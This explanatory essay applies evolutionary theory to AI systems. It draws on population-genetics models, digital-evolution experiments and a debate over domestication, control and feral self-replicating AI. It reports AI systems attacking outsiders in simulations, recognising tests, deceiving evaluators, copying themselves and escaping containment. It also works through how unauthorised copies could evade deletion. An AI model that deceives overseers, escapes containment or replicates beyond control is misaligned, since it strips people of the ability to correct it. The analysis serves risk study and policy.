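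Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that something similar could happen to people and their AI devices. Society would have to require everyone to carry a device, and children would have to inherit their parents' AI, which could simply mean copying its algorithms onto a new device at birth. Families would then pass on different combinations of people and AI. If some combinations left more descendants than others, selection would favour AI that helped its family to reproduce.

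An experiment with bacteria shows that selection of this kind can outweigh selection among the parts. Rainey's colleagues filled 60 small wells with a mixture of red and green fluorescent bacteria. The green bacteria grew faster. Every 48 hours they discarded half of the communities and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, green bacteria took over completely within 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an even mixture, mixed communities survived, even though the green bacteria still grew faster within each well.

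The comparison with AI has a timing problem. The experimenters could reset the balance every two days, but if companies replace their models every six months and people have children at 30, models will go through 60 rounds of selection for every one among families. Over 60 rounds, a variant with a 5% copying advantage becomes about 19 times as common relative to its rivals. Families would also have to keep their inherited AI, whereas people now switch models whenever they like. Without the strict rules that Rainey describes, selection among pairs would be much too weak to restrain selection among models.

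Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, distinguishes this route from two others. In the first, AI shapes the conditions in which people reproduce but does not itself reproduce. Rainey thinks today's language models broadly fit this description, because developers retrain and update them, and the models don't form lineages of their own. In the second, AI systems reproduce independently and form partnerships with people, as microbes do with their hosts. The partners' interests could then diverge, and keeping them together would take policing, penalties or the freedom to choose another partner. Rainey also describes how something that arises inside an organism can start to reproduce for itself, as the facial tumours of Tasmanian devils did. These tumours began as one animal's cells and now spread from devil to devil, evolving at their hosts' expense. In a magazine article,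 Rainey (2023) warned that self-replicating AI could likewise spread beyond human control.

Even a successful merger might not be good for people. Selection on the pair would favour whatever left the most descendants, whether or not it made people healthy, free or happy. The cells of an animal's body, for example, share its reproductive fate completely, yet most of them die without descendants. Rainey points out that the parts of a new individual give up much of their autonomy, and he worries that someone with bad intentions could engineer such a transition.

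## Generations, selection strength and time

If a dangerous trait helps AI systems spread, it could come to dominate the population in a day or over several centuries. The time depends on the size of the advantage, the length of a generation, and whether anything changes the trait or removes the advantage first.

### How fast a favoured trait spreads

Let $p$ be the share of systems with a trait, and suppose that each of them leaves $1+s$ copies for every copy that another system leaves. The odds of the trait, $p/(1-p)$, then grow by a factor of $1+s$ each generation. After $n$ generations,

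$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,(1+s)^n.$$

When a trait's frequency rises from 1% to 99%, its odds rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. If the odds grow by a fraction $s$ each generation, this takes $\ln 9801/\ln(1+s)$ generations, which is about 311 if $s$ is 3% and 23 if $s$ is 50%.

| Advantage ($s$) | Generations from 1% to 99% | With hourly generations | With monthly generations | With yearly generations |
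|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 924 | 38 days | 77 years | 924 years |
| 3% | 311 | 13 days | 26 years | 311 years |
| 10% | 96 | 4 days | 8 years | 96 years |
| 50% | 23 | 1 day | 2 years | 23 years |
| 900% | 4 | 4 hours | 4 months | 4 years |

These figures assume that the advantage stays constant, that every copy keeps the trait, and that the population is large enough for luck to average out. Controls slow the trait's spread even when they fail to stop it. If a trait raises adoption by 50% but controls eliminate a fifth of its carriers each generation, carriers leave 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 copies for every copy that non-carriers leave. The trait still takes over, but it takes 50 generations instead of 23.

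### A single new variant

A trait that has just appeared starts with one carrier, not 1% of the population. Yudkowsky works through this case in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), using two standard formulas from population genetics. In a population of $N$, a new mutation with a small advantage $s$ has

$$\text{chance of fixation} \approx 2s, \qquad \text{generations to fixation} \approx \frac{2\ln N}{s},$$

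where fixation means that the whole population ends up with the mutation. With a 3% advantage and a population of 100,000, the mutation has a 6% chance of fixation and needs about 768 generations to get there.

The chance is low because a small average advantage gives a lone carrier little protection from bad luck. If the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.03, the first carrier has a 36% chance of leaving none. The time formula follows from the odds growing by a factor of $1+s$ each generation. Going from one carrier to all but one multiplies the odds by roughly $N^2$, and $\ln(1+s)$ is close to $s$ when $s$ is small. The mutation takes about 310 of the 768 generations to go from 1% to 99%, and the rest pass while its frequency is below 1% or above 99%.

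The $2s$ formula works only for small advantages in large populations. At $s$ = 50%, it gives a 100% chance that the trait takes over, while the full calculation gives about 58%. In a very small population, luck matters much more than a small advantage. Suppose one of ten competing models has a trait with a 3% advantage, and models are replaced by random copying weighted by that advantage. The trait takes over about 13% of the time, compared with 10% with no advantage. Selection among a handful of leading AI models can therefore do little to favor small advantages, however long it runs.

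Structures with several parts take even longer to evolve, because one part may be useful only once another is common. In Yudkowsky's example, gene B gives a 5% advantage to individuals that also have gene A. While only 1% of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05%, and a new copy of B has a 0.1% chance of fixation. B usually can't spread until A has, which takes about a thousand generations, and a third gene that depends on B adds a further delay.

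### What counts as an AI generation

Hendrycks argues that the number of generations matters, not the number of years, and that several AI generations could pass in a few minutes. He imagines AIs editing their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour. His upper figure of a billion generations in a human lifetime would require a new generation every 2.5 seconds for 80 years.

The formulas do not specify how many years a generation lasts. A round of selection requires more than an edit. Someone or something must make new variants, the variants must differ in success, and the successful ones must supply the next round. A generation therefore lasts at least as long as the slowest of these steps. If an AI rewrites itself a thousand times an hour but customers take a month to work out which version they prefer, selection by customers can happen at most once a month. An automatic test could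 choose between versions within seconds, but it would select for passing the test, which may have little to do with what spreads in the market.

Counting each frontier model release as a generation can make selection look too fast. The testing firm Artificial Analysis noted in November 2026 that Gemini 4 Neon was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. At that rate, a company would release about 30 models a year. If each were a generation, a trait with a 50% advantage would go from 1% to 99% in about nine months, and one with a 3% advantage in a little over ten years. However, models released a few weeks apart probably overlapped in development, so the success of one could hardly have determined how the company trained the next. If it takes six months for a model's success to shape its successor, the same changes would take about 11 years and 155 years.

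Running agents and prompts turn over much faster. Agents can start, finish a task and stop within minutes, but a trait they pick up may not outlast them. In Vaid's experiments on cheating, a single handover to a fresh agent removed most of the effect of having seen a teammate cheat. Prompts and memory files keep their wording when agents copy them, so texts could be selected quickly and passed on faithfully. This selection would change what the agents read but not the model's weights.

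In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky suggests a more careful way to count generations, which is to add up over time the fraction of the population that is newly created. If a company replaces a tenth of its agents every week, ten weeks make one generation, even if each new agent takes only a second to start.

By this measure, fast copying doesn't guarantee many generations. A program that starts as one copy and doubles every hour reaches a trillion copies in 40 hours, after only 40 doublings. If one variant leaves 3% more copies per doubling, its share rises from 1% to about 3% in that time. The population will eventually run out of hardware, and further selection then requires new copies to replace old ones.

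### Evolution inside computers

Researchers have run digital evolution for thousands of generations, which helps separate the effect of speed from the effect of what they rewarded. The biologist Thomas Ray built one of the best-known systems, Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes starting each run with one program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. Random errors altered the copies. When memory filled up, the system deleted programs, and it was more likely to delete older and more error-prone ones.

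About 375 of Tierra's original programs fitted in memory, and each executed 813 instructions to copy itself, so a generation took roughly 300,000 instructions. Ray's laptop ran that many in about a minute and a half. Generations lasting minutes therefore existed in 1991 and are not just speculation about future AI.

When Tierra favoured small programs, they improved quickly and then stopped. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray reports that the best run produced a 22-instruction program that copied itself with 5.75 times less processing than its ancestor. Such runs reached their limits within as little as 300 million instructions, or roughly 1,000 to 1,500 generations. Others got stuck at 27 or 30 instructions, however long Ray left them running. In runs where size made no difference to a program's share of processing time, typical sizes stayed much the same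 for 600 to nearly 5,000 generations, then rose from around 80 instructions to several hundred within a few generations. Someone who knew only the number of generations could not have predicted how much the programs would change.

Parasites appeared much sooner, typically within the first few million instructions, or around ten generations. One kind needed only a single changed bit, which made a program miscalculate its own length and produce offspring of 45 instructions that lacked the copying code. These offspring reproduced by running their neighbours' copying code. Programs resistant to parasites evolved later, followed by parasites that overcame the resistance. Ray had set the rules for sharing memory and processing time, but he had not rewarded parasitism.

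In Avida, a later system, researchers chose which abilities to reward. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003), programs gained extra processing speed for performing any of nine logic functions. The hardest, called EQU, compares two strings of 32 binary digits and reports where they match. Performing EQU multiplied a program's speed by 32, while performing one of the easiest functions doubled it. Each population contained 3,600 programs and ran for 15,873 generations, measured by the original program's copying time. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In the population studied most closely, it first appeared after roughly 4,400 generations, and 35 of the program's 60 instructions were essential to it.

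Lenski and his colleagues then ran 50 populations in which only EQU earned a reward. None evolved it, although these populations produced more genotypes on average (21.5 million compared with 12.2 million). Selection did not preserve the simpler functions from which EQU could be built. For complex abilities, useful intermediate steps can matter more than additional generations.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that changed coding agents by design rather than through random errors. It started with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write software. At each step, the system chose an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent examined its own failures on a set of coding problems, proposed an improvement and rewrote its own code. The new agent entered the archive if it could still edit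 code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 steps, the share of problems solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks, or roughly four hours for each new agent. The best agent is at most 80 generations from the first, and probably far fewer, because the agents form a branching family tree. Two of its ancestors did worse than their own parents, and a system that kept only the current best agent would have discarded them.

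The language model inside the agents never changed, but the agents inherited better editing tools and habits such as making several attempts and picking the best. These improvements also worked with a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Using that model, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench problems and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%. A trait in the surrounding software can therefore survive a change of model, so the software could go through many generations between one model and the next.

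Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people still decided what counted as success, because they chose the benchmarks. People also fixed the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in the agents. Some other systems leave less of the process fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the procedure for making changes can also be changed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. Both developments could speed up the production of variants, but neither by itself gives agents control over what counts as success.

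### When design or a change of pressure comes first

Developers can change a trait in the next model without waiting for selection. Yudkowsky compares selection with a programmer who designs a mechanism of a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon and then posts the code online for anyone to copy. In the security simulations described earlier, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, though the drop may be partly due to the newer model recognising the test. Selection would take about 210 generations to reduce a trait from 60% of a population to 0.3% if systems without it left 3% more copies. Anthropic's developers may have achieved much of that reduction in a single update.

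A new training method could make models worse just as quickly, so a forecast based only on the copying advantage would miss both improvements and declines.

Selection can also run out of time because the advantage disappears. If it differs from one generation to the next, the odds grow by

$$(1+s_1)(1+s_2)\cdots(1+s_n).$$

If generations are monthly and carriers of a trait leave 3% more copies than others, the trait goes from 1% of the population to only 2% in two years. If customers or regulators then turn against the trait and its carriers leave 3% fewer copies than others, it falls back to about 1% in another two years. With an advantage of 50%, it would have reached 99% before the reversal. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days of release, so users' approval had no time to affect a second generation.

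Forecasting is even harder when an AI designs its own successors, because they may have little in common with it. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, represents this process as a branching tree of programs that never returns to an earlier design. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power that people give its descendants. Harris shows that average fitness need not rise over time and can fall towards zero, because the basic model allows programs to design worse successors.

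Long-run selection depends on the success of a program's whole line of descent. Suppose one line alternates between programs that leave three successors and programs that leave half a successor on average, while every program in another line leaves 1.3. The first line grows 1.5-fold every two generations and the second grows 1.69-fold, so the second eventually outnumbers the first, even though the first starts with a program more than twice as fit.

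Harris gets a more familiar result by also assuming that fitness has an upper limit and that every AI has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself. Fitness then converges on the highest value the process can reach. The second assumption is fairly plausible for AI, since developers can keep a good model's files and go on using them. If deceiving human evaluators adds to fitness on top of real ability, selection in this model favours both, which supports Hendrycks's worry. But convergence happens in the long run, so the result doesn't by itself show that selection would finish before people changed the criteria.

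### When one system wins

A single system could also end the competition. Yudkowsky's example is a self-copying nanomachine that converts the whole Earth into copies of itself. If the copies are practically identical and last almost for ever, less than one generation might pass between the end of the conversion and the death of the Sun. With no variation left, the selection term of the Price equation is zero.

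Such an outcome could be catastrophic, but the machine's traits would depend on its designers and on whatever allowed it to win, not on a long history of selection. The same would apply to an AI that took over everything in one step, although its copies might later diverge and compete with one another.

Hendrycks thinks many AIs are more likely than one. He expects abilities to improve gradually while different AI systems spread, because customers want specialised systems and many systems can work in parallel. He also describes an optimistic but, in his view, very unlikely scenario in which one trustworthy company dominates the market and its researchers' intentions shape nearly all advanced AI. In both cases, a forecast based on selection depends on competition lasting long enough for the favoured trait to spread.

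### Why a few generations may be enough

Design can also make selection faster. In its account of the paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says that evolvable AI could inherit improvements made during use and develop by design, without waiting for useful mutations. Steels calls the potential speed "deeply alarming".

A result known as Fisher's fundamental theorem makes this argument more precise. If successors are exact copies, average fitness $\bar f$ rises in one generation by

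$$\Delta\bar f = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\bar f},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(f)$ is the variance in fitness. Suppose half of a population leaves one copy each and the other half leaves 1.03. Average fitness then rises by about 0.0002 in a generation. If the better half leaves 1.5 copies instead, it rises by 0.05, or about 225 times as much. Designers who produce a few very different products can give selection far more to work with than random errors usually would.

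A single very strong round of selection can produce nearly all of the change in a population. If an antibiotic kills 99.9% of sensitive bacteria and spares the resistant ones, a resistant strain goes from 1% of the population to 91% in one treatment. Similarly, if a company runs two models equally often and retires one, every trait found only in the remaining model goes from 50% of the company's agents to 100%, even if the company chose on price alone.

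This weakens Boudry's claim that a desire for self-preservation or dominance would have to be programmed directly or arise from "thousands of generations of blind selection". Results from Avida support roughly that many generations for a complicated ability built from random errors. Tierra's parasites, however, needed only one mutation and about ten generations, because the code they exploited already existed. Boudry also traces apparently deceptive behaviour in language models to the human writing they learn from. If that is right, selection would only have to spread the models that show it most. His better defence is that companies retrain models that misbehave, so the behaviour loses its advantage.

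Müller and colleagues reply to Boudry that any estimate of the timescale deserves little confidence, because AI development is secretive and progress can accelerate itself. This is a fair objection to confident claims that thousands of generations must pass, but it applies equally to confident claims that the danger is near. A forecaster could narrow the uncertainty by measuring how much more often people copy systems with the trait, and how many rounds of copying occur before developers next change the trait.

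## Who controls the copying of AI systems

The number of rounds of copying before somebody intervenes depends on who does the copying. At present, people decide when to train, release, copy or withdraw nearly every AI system, much as farmers decide which animals to breed. Boudry and Friederich disagree with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry about how much this control protects people and how easily people could lose it.

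### Domestication and ferality

Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction, and Boudry and Friederich apply the same test to AI. Control comes in degrees, and many biologists regard house cats as only partly domesticated because most roam unsupervised and choose their own mates. Today's AI systems meet the test more clearly than cats do. OpenAI's staff decided to build GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by competing with other language models and making slightly different copies of itself. Some developers run evolutionary searches inside a closed environment, but people decide when to start the search and what to do with the winners.

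People can direct evolution by choosing which variants to create and by choosing which ones reproduce. Boudry and Friederich think the second choice matters more. Plant breeders sometimes bombard genes with radiation without knowing which mutations will result, but they decide which plants to grow next.

Domesticated systems, such as fighting dogs and AI bred for war, can still be dangerous. An American Bully XL can endanger even its owner. If an army succeeds in breeding AI systems that do what it wants, they will mainly endanger the people it targets.

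People can also contain a population without domesticating it. Boudry and Friederich quote a scenario from Domingos in which an army tries to breed the ultimate soldier. Millions of robots fight inside a guarded wall for control of a factory, and the winners use its 3-D printers to build their offspring. The army keeps the robots contained, but the fighting determines which ones reproduce.

AI systems would go feral if they started copying themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do. If the copies also varied, natural selection could begin, and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be very dangerous. The danger might take time to develop, because a feral system would start with the traits its developers gave it. A reader of Boudry's essay on the subject makes this point about feral dogs, which still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than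 bite them. But a system bred by the imaginary army would be dangerous from the first copy.

*Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, notes that domestication often leaves organisms poorly suited to life without human control, but that many domesticated species have established themselves in the wild anyway. Boudry and Friederich suggest that sufficiently intelligent feral AI systems might plan their own evolution rather than evolve blindly, in which case their plans would matter more than how lions and parasites evolved.

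### Many breeders

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that this picture assumes a central breeder. Some developers publish their models' weights, which anyone can then copy and modify cheaply. Users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. In a passage that Boudry quotes, the three write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology".

Boudry replies that selection by many people still counts as breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped their crops without a central programme, often through unconscious decisions. He adds that people who want different things will shape AI in different ways, as owners did with dogs, which makes it less likely that all systems will end up selfish.

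Whether variety among the users who choose which AI systems to copy protects people depends on whether they share a pool of systems. Suppose nine users in ten dislike a trait and copy systems with it 10% less than others, while the tenth wants the trait and copies systems with it three times as much as others. If everyone chooses from the same pool, systems with the trait leave 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.11 copies for every copy left by other systems, so the trait spreads even though most users dislike it. If the two groups keep separate pools, as breeders of different dogs do, the trait takes over in the small pool and declines in the large one. Developers of open models constantly borrow from one another, so their situation is closer to a shared pool.

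Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also argue that selection continues after a company has finished with a model. The company may choose docile systems, but a social media platform may then favour those that hold people's attention, and criminals may favour those good at attacking computers. Boudry accepts that this could do harm and compares it to tobacco companies making cigarettes as appealing and addictive as possible. He insists that the harm still comes from human aims such as profit, not from blind evolution.

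The three biologists and AI researchers ask who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar, or cannabis for more of its active ingredient. Boudry finds such talk misleading. He compares it to saying that a poodle's genes manipulate people into finding it cute, when we already know that people bred poodles because they liked them.

Boudry is right about the cause, which matters for the remedy because a government can tax or sue a tobacco company but not a virus. But his answer doesn't make the harmful trait less likely to spread. One of the later pressures that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry mention also threatens domestication. If users favour systems that get past filters, they may weaken the controls that every other breeder depends on.

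### Breeding for intelligence

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, breeders kept control of farm animals because the traits they selected, such as milk or wool, had no effect on that control. But developers select AI for intelligence, the advantage that lets people control animals. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry therefore expect successful breeding to make AI harder to control.

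Boudry answers that programmers have improved chess programs for decades, until the programs easily beat every grandmaster, and they are no harder to control than before. The example shows that skill doesn't have to bring a wish to escape. It is less informative about an agent that writes software, uses the internet and deals with people, because the skills that make such an agent useful, unlike skill at chess, could also help it get around its overseers.

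Breeders have also selected directly for controllability. The HUN-REN Centre itself notes that thousands of years of breeding made domestic animals more controllable, which would be surprising if breeders had selected only for milk and wool. AI developers can do the same, but their systems may perform somewhat worse as a result.

The size of that loss depends on how strongly the two traits conflict. Suppose a company has many candidate models, and the correlation between capability and controllability is −0.5, so more capable models tend to be harder to control. If the company keeps candidates that average one standard deviation above the mean in capability, their controllability will average half a standard deviation below the mean. If it instead selects equally hard on the sum of the two traits, each measured in standard deviations, both will average half a standard deviation above the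 mean. This assumes that both traits follow a bell curve and that models pass them on fully.

In this example, a company can improve both traits at once, but it gives up half of the capability it could have gained. Competition may make companies unwilling to do that. They also have to measure controllability correctly, which is difficult if models behave better when they recognise a test. Boudry cites a commentator who finds that competition has pushed companies to build better alignment tools, and that newer models score better on alignment tests. These findings are encouraging about companies' willingness to invest in alignment, but the higher scores could also come from models recognising the tests.

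### What each kind of control predicts

Much of the dispute becomes clearer if we separate three cases: a single controller decides which systems get copied, many people decide without coordinating, or no person decides. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's breeder scenario covers the first case, and their ecosystem scenario covers the third. They classify the second case differently from Boudry.

| Who decides what gets copied | What should spread | How people could reverse it |
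|---|---|---|
| One controller | Traits the controller wants, and side effects it does not notice | Withdraw the systems |
| Many uncoordinated people | Traits favoured by those who copy most, even if they harm others | Change people's incentives, for instance through taxes or liability |
| No person | Whatever leaves the most copies, including ways of avoiding deletion | Delete copies faster than new ones appear |

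When one company controls which AI systems are copied, a selection argument adds little to a description of what that company wants and can measure. The company can also reverse a mistake quickly, as OpenAI did when it withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o.

When many parties decide which AI systems get copied, a selection argument needs evidence about the market. The economic cases suggest that a harmful trait can last for decades if its owners bear little of the harm and nobody can withdraw it in one step.

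Parasites and cuckoos are strong evidence about AI only when no human selects which systems are copied, because only that case resembles nature closely enough. Without a human selector, a trait can spread just by increasing the number of copies, as parasitism did in Tierra, even if it is neither clever nor hostile.

### The exchange in PNAS

In a July 2026 letter in PNAS, Boudry argued that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close AI is to dangerous Darwinian evolution. Müller and colleagues replied by appealing to the precautionary principle, which the 1992 Rio Declaration formulated for environmental threats. The principle holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Müller and colleagues argue that because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, policy should address the worst outcomes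 within the range of expert opinion.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm. Opposition to nuclear power led countries to burn more fossil fuel, and the air pollution killed tens of thousands of people. Several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine over a risk of blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine. He accepts that a narrower precautionary principle might make sense for irreversible catastrophes.

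Boudry also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the two sides are closer on policy than this suggests. Such a ban would give up few of AI's benefits, so his examples give little reason to oppose it. They are more relevant to the demand for centralised control over all AI reproduction, which would presumably stop developers from publishing model weights. Many people now use these weights for harmless purposes.

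Müller and colleagues also repeat that tests of a system's behaviour can miss rare disasters. For example, if a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, its developer can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about once in 1,000 uses, so a million uses could still bring almost a thousand failures. Boudry again compares relying on such tests to breeding dogs without understanding their genes. But unlike a breeder who misses a fault in one puppy, a developer who misses a fault in a model may copy it to millions of users before anyone notices.

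Müller and colleagues also think that AI systems could use deception to gain leverage over people, which would give them the means to reproduce. Boudry answers that language models only appear to deceive. In nature, deception helps the deceiving organism have more offspring, but fooling people has no effect on how widely a deployed model spreads.

A model that fools its developer's tests is more likely to reach the public, and one that flatters users may get the high ratings that shape its successor. Whether deception helps a model spread depends on how often developers catch it and retrain the model, which can't be inferred from the definition of deception.

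Müller and colleagues point out that AI models have already copied themselves in tests. They accept that this ability did not come from evolution, but they think it could lead to an ecosystem scenario. For that to happen, a feral population would also have to make copies faster than people deleted them.

### Computer viruses as a precedent

Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, either by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose, but he doesn't expect this to end the world. New computer viruses often gain a temporary advantage, but defenders update their software long before every computer is infected, and decades of this have passed without a true catastrophe. He expects obedient AI systems to help hunt down feral ones. He also notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

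Defenders' record against computer viruses is reassuring, but less so for software that evolves. Although a few viruses change their own code, most make identical copies, so people usually have to write the next version. Defenders have therefore had little experience with software that gets better at evading them without a programmer's help.

The comparison with parasites has a similar limit. Many parasites need living hosts, so a parasite that killed all its hosts would die out too. Feral AI would need computers and electricity, which people supply for now. As an exception, Boudry mentions that human hunters helped drive several large animal species to extinction, but he adds that feral AI would face competition from domesticated AI.

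### Whether control has to be complete

The HUN-REN Centre says that human control over AI reproduction must be "absolute and complete". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect anything weaker to select for evasion, and Boudry agrees that attempts to wipe out feral AI would have this effect.

Yet incomplete control can end an outbreak. Suppose every unauthorised copy of an AI system would make three more, but defenders find and delete 70% of the copies before they can. Each copy then leaves an average of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 successors. Starting from one copy, the expected total is

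$$1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.9} = 10.$$

The chain dies out after ten copies on average, including the first. Most chains are much shorter, because in 70% of cases defenders delete the first copy before it makes another.

Each new copy is also a chance for something to go wrong. *The role of evolution in the emergence of infectious diseases* (Antia, Regoes and colleagues, 2003) studied the same problem in diseases that people catch from animals. A disease cannot cause an epidemic if each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. But the closer that average is to one, the longer the chains of infection last, and the more chances the disease has to evolve into a form that spreads on its own.

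For AI, let $R$ be the average number of successors that a copy leaves, and let $\mu$ be the chance that a new copy is a variant that defenders cannot delete. If $\mu$ is small, the chance that one chain produces such a variant is approximately

$$\frac{\mu R}{1-R},$$

where $R/(1-R)$ is the average number of new copies in the chain. The table uses a $\mu$ of one in 1,000, a figure chosen only for illustration.

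| Copies deleted before they reproduce | Successors per copy | Average copies in a chain | Chance that one chain produces an escaping variant | Chance that at least one of 100 chains does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.9 | 10 | 0.8% | 56% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.15% | 14% |
| 90% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.04% | 4% |
| 99% | 0.03 | 1.03 | 0.003% | 0.3% |

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are right that stricter control gives evasion a larger advantage. When defenders delete 70% of ordinary copies, a variant that avoids deletion leaves 3.3 times as many successors as the others. When they delete 99%, it leaves 100 times as many. But stricter control also leaves far fewer copies in which the variant could arise, and in this model that reduction outweighs the larger advantage. Raising deletion from 70% to 90% cuts the risk from each chain by a factor of about 19.

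Escape is also less likely when it takes more changes. *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens* explains that if a disease needs several mutations in succession, each one lowers its chance of emerging by a factor roughly proportional to the mutation probability. With 70% deletion, about one chain in 120 produces an escape variant if escape takes a single change, but only about one in 14,000 does if it takes two and the first has no effect by itself.

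A variant can spread without avoiding deletion completely. If it reduces the deletion rate from 70% to 60%, each copy leaves 1.2 successors on average. The variant still dies out about 82% of the time, because defenders may happen to delete its first few copies, but otherwise it grows without limit.

Biologists can usually treat $\mu$ as small because mutations are random and most don't help. An AI system that can redesign its copies might produce evasive ones much more often. If a tenth of new copies could avoid deletion, 18% of chains would escape under 70% deletion. If the first system to go feral could already avoid deletion, the calculation would give no reason to expect deletion to stop it.

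Preventing new chains is as important as deleting old ones. Cadotte (2026) proves in *Evolutionary AI Control* that unauthorised copies can accumulate even if each leaves fewer than one successor on average, provided that authorised systems keep starting new chains. For example, if five new chains start in every round and each copy leaves an average of 0.9 successors, the number of unauthorised copies levels off at an average of 50. Defenders would also face the hundred chains in the table's last column within 20 rounds. If the supply of new chains grows by 10% a round, the number of unauthorised copies eventually grows just as fast, even though every chain dies out.

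Health workers eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone, partly by finding cases quickly and vaccinating the people around them. But as Boudry notes, it is the only human infectious disease that people have eradicated. Complete control is a sensible aim for self-copying AI, but incomplete control can also work if outbreaks are rare, defenders act before most copies reproduce, and evasion is hard to acquire.

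### From warnings to thresholds

To decide when a particular system needs tighter control, Rana and Singh propose that regulators look for five properties:

1. The system can create new instances of itself.
2. Prompts, memories, tools, code or other features persist from one instance to the next.
3. Something alters those features, such as fine-tuning or self-modification.
4. Some versions do better than others because of rewards, benchmarks, sales or success at avoiding controls.
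5. The system can act on its surroundings, for instance through a web browser, cloud computers or robots.

They would also require developers of powerful agents to keep records of descent covering prompts, memories, tools and modified models. These records would help researchers test whether successors inherit a dangerous trait.

A system can have these properties and still be under human control. The Darwin Gödel Machine clearly has most of them, yet people choose its tests and can stop it. Rana and Singh's conditions for release address human control more directly. Under them, an agent could not obtain cloud computers by itself or put itself into service without supervision. Developers would be able to revoke any version and would have to test in advance that it accepts being shut down.

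Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but most of these conditions are prohibitions with no number attached. The removal calculation suggests three quantities to measure: how often unauthorised copies appear, what share defenders delete before the copies reproduce, and how many successors each copy leaves. A regulator could require the last figure to stay well below one in realistic trials. The margin should be wide because the trials might miss a variant that is better at hiding.

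Müller, Steels and Szathmáry would go further. In the abstract of their paper, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they propose controlling replication, treating model variants as genetic material and changing the pressures on AI systems so that deception no longer gives them an advantage. They want control of replication to be centralised, which would replace many breeders with one and make it easier to withdraw a dangerous system, but much would then depend on what that breeder wanted.

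### Hendrycks's institutions

Hendrycks doubts that making individual AI systems safe will be enough, because agents with acceptable goals can still produce a result that none of them wants. His example is from 2010, when the US Department of Agriculture was urging Americans to eat more cheese while the Food and Drug Administration was urging them to eat less saturated fat.

War gives competitors a stronger reason to accept danger. Hendrycks imagines leaders who believe they will certainly lose the war unless they give their AI weapons more freedom, which carries a 10% chance of losing control of them. They may reasonably take the risk. If both sides take it and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one side loses control is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. Each country still domesticates its own weapons, in that it decides which ones to build and copy.

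Hendrycks therefore looks to institutions as well as to the design of each system. He suggests that cooperative AIs could band together to stop selfish ones from exploiting others. Anthropologists have described this arrangement in human groups and call it a reverse dominance hierarchy. He also wants government regulation. Boudry's proposal to use obedient AI against feral AI is very similar to Hendrycks's idea of a cooperative alliance, though he and Hendrycks disagree about how likely AI is to become selfish.

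Both versions work only if the cooperative systems are stronger than their opponents and stay cooperative. Some dependence on people would help keep them cooperative. For instance, if they could not copy themselves, people could replace any that misbehaved. Regulation has a different weakness, since it applies only where governments adopt and enforce it.

### The state of control in late 2026

The leading companies still decide which of their models to train and release, but have had trouble containing them. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's caution to an incident involving Hugging Face and to early evidence that a forthcoming model might reach its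 "Critical" level of hacking ability.

OpenAI paused training again from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), its kill switch failed. Containment is one of the barriers that keep a system from going feral, although a system that reaches the internet does not necessarily reproduce there. During the pause, the company argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour. It admitted that matching the rigour of such documents in aviation or nuclear power is still an aspiration.

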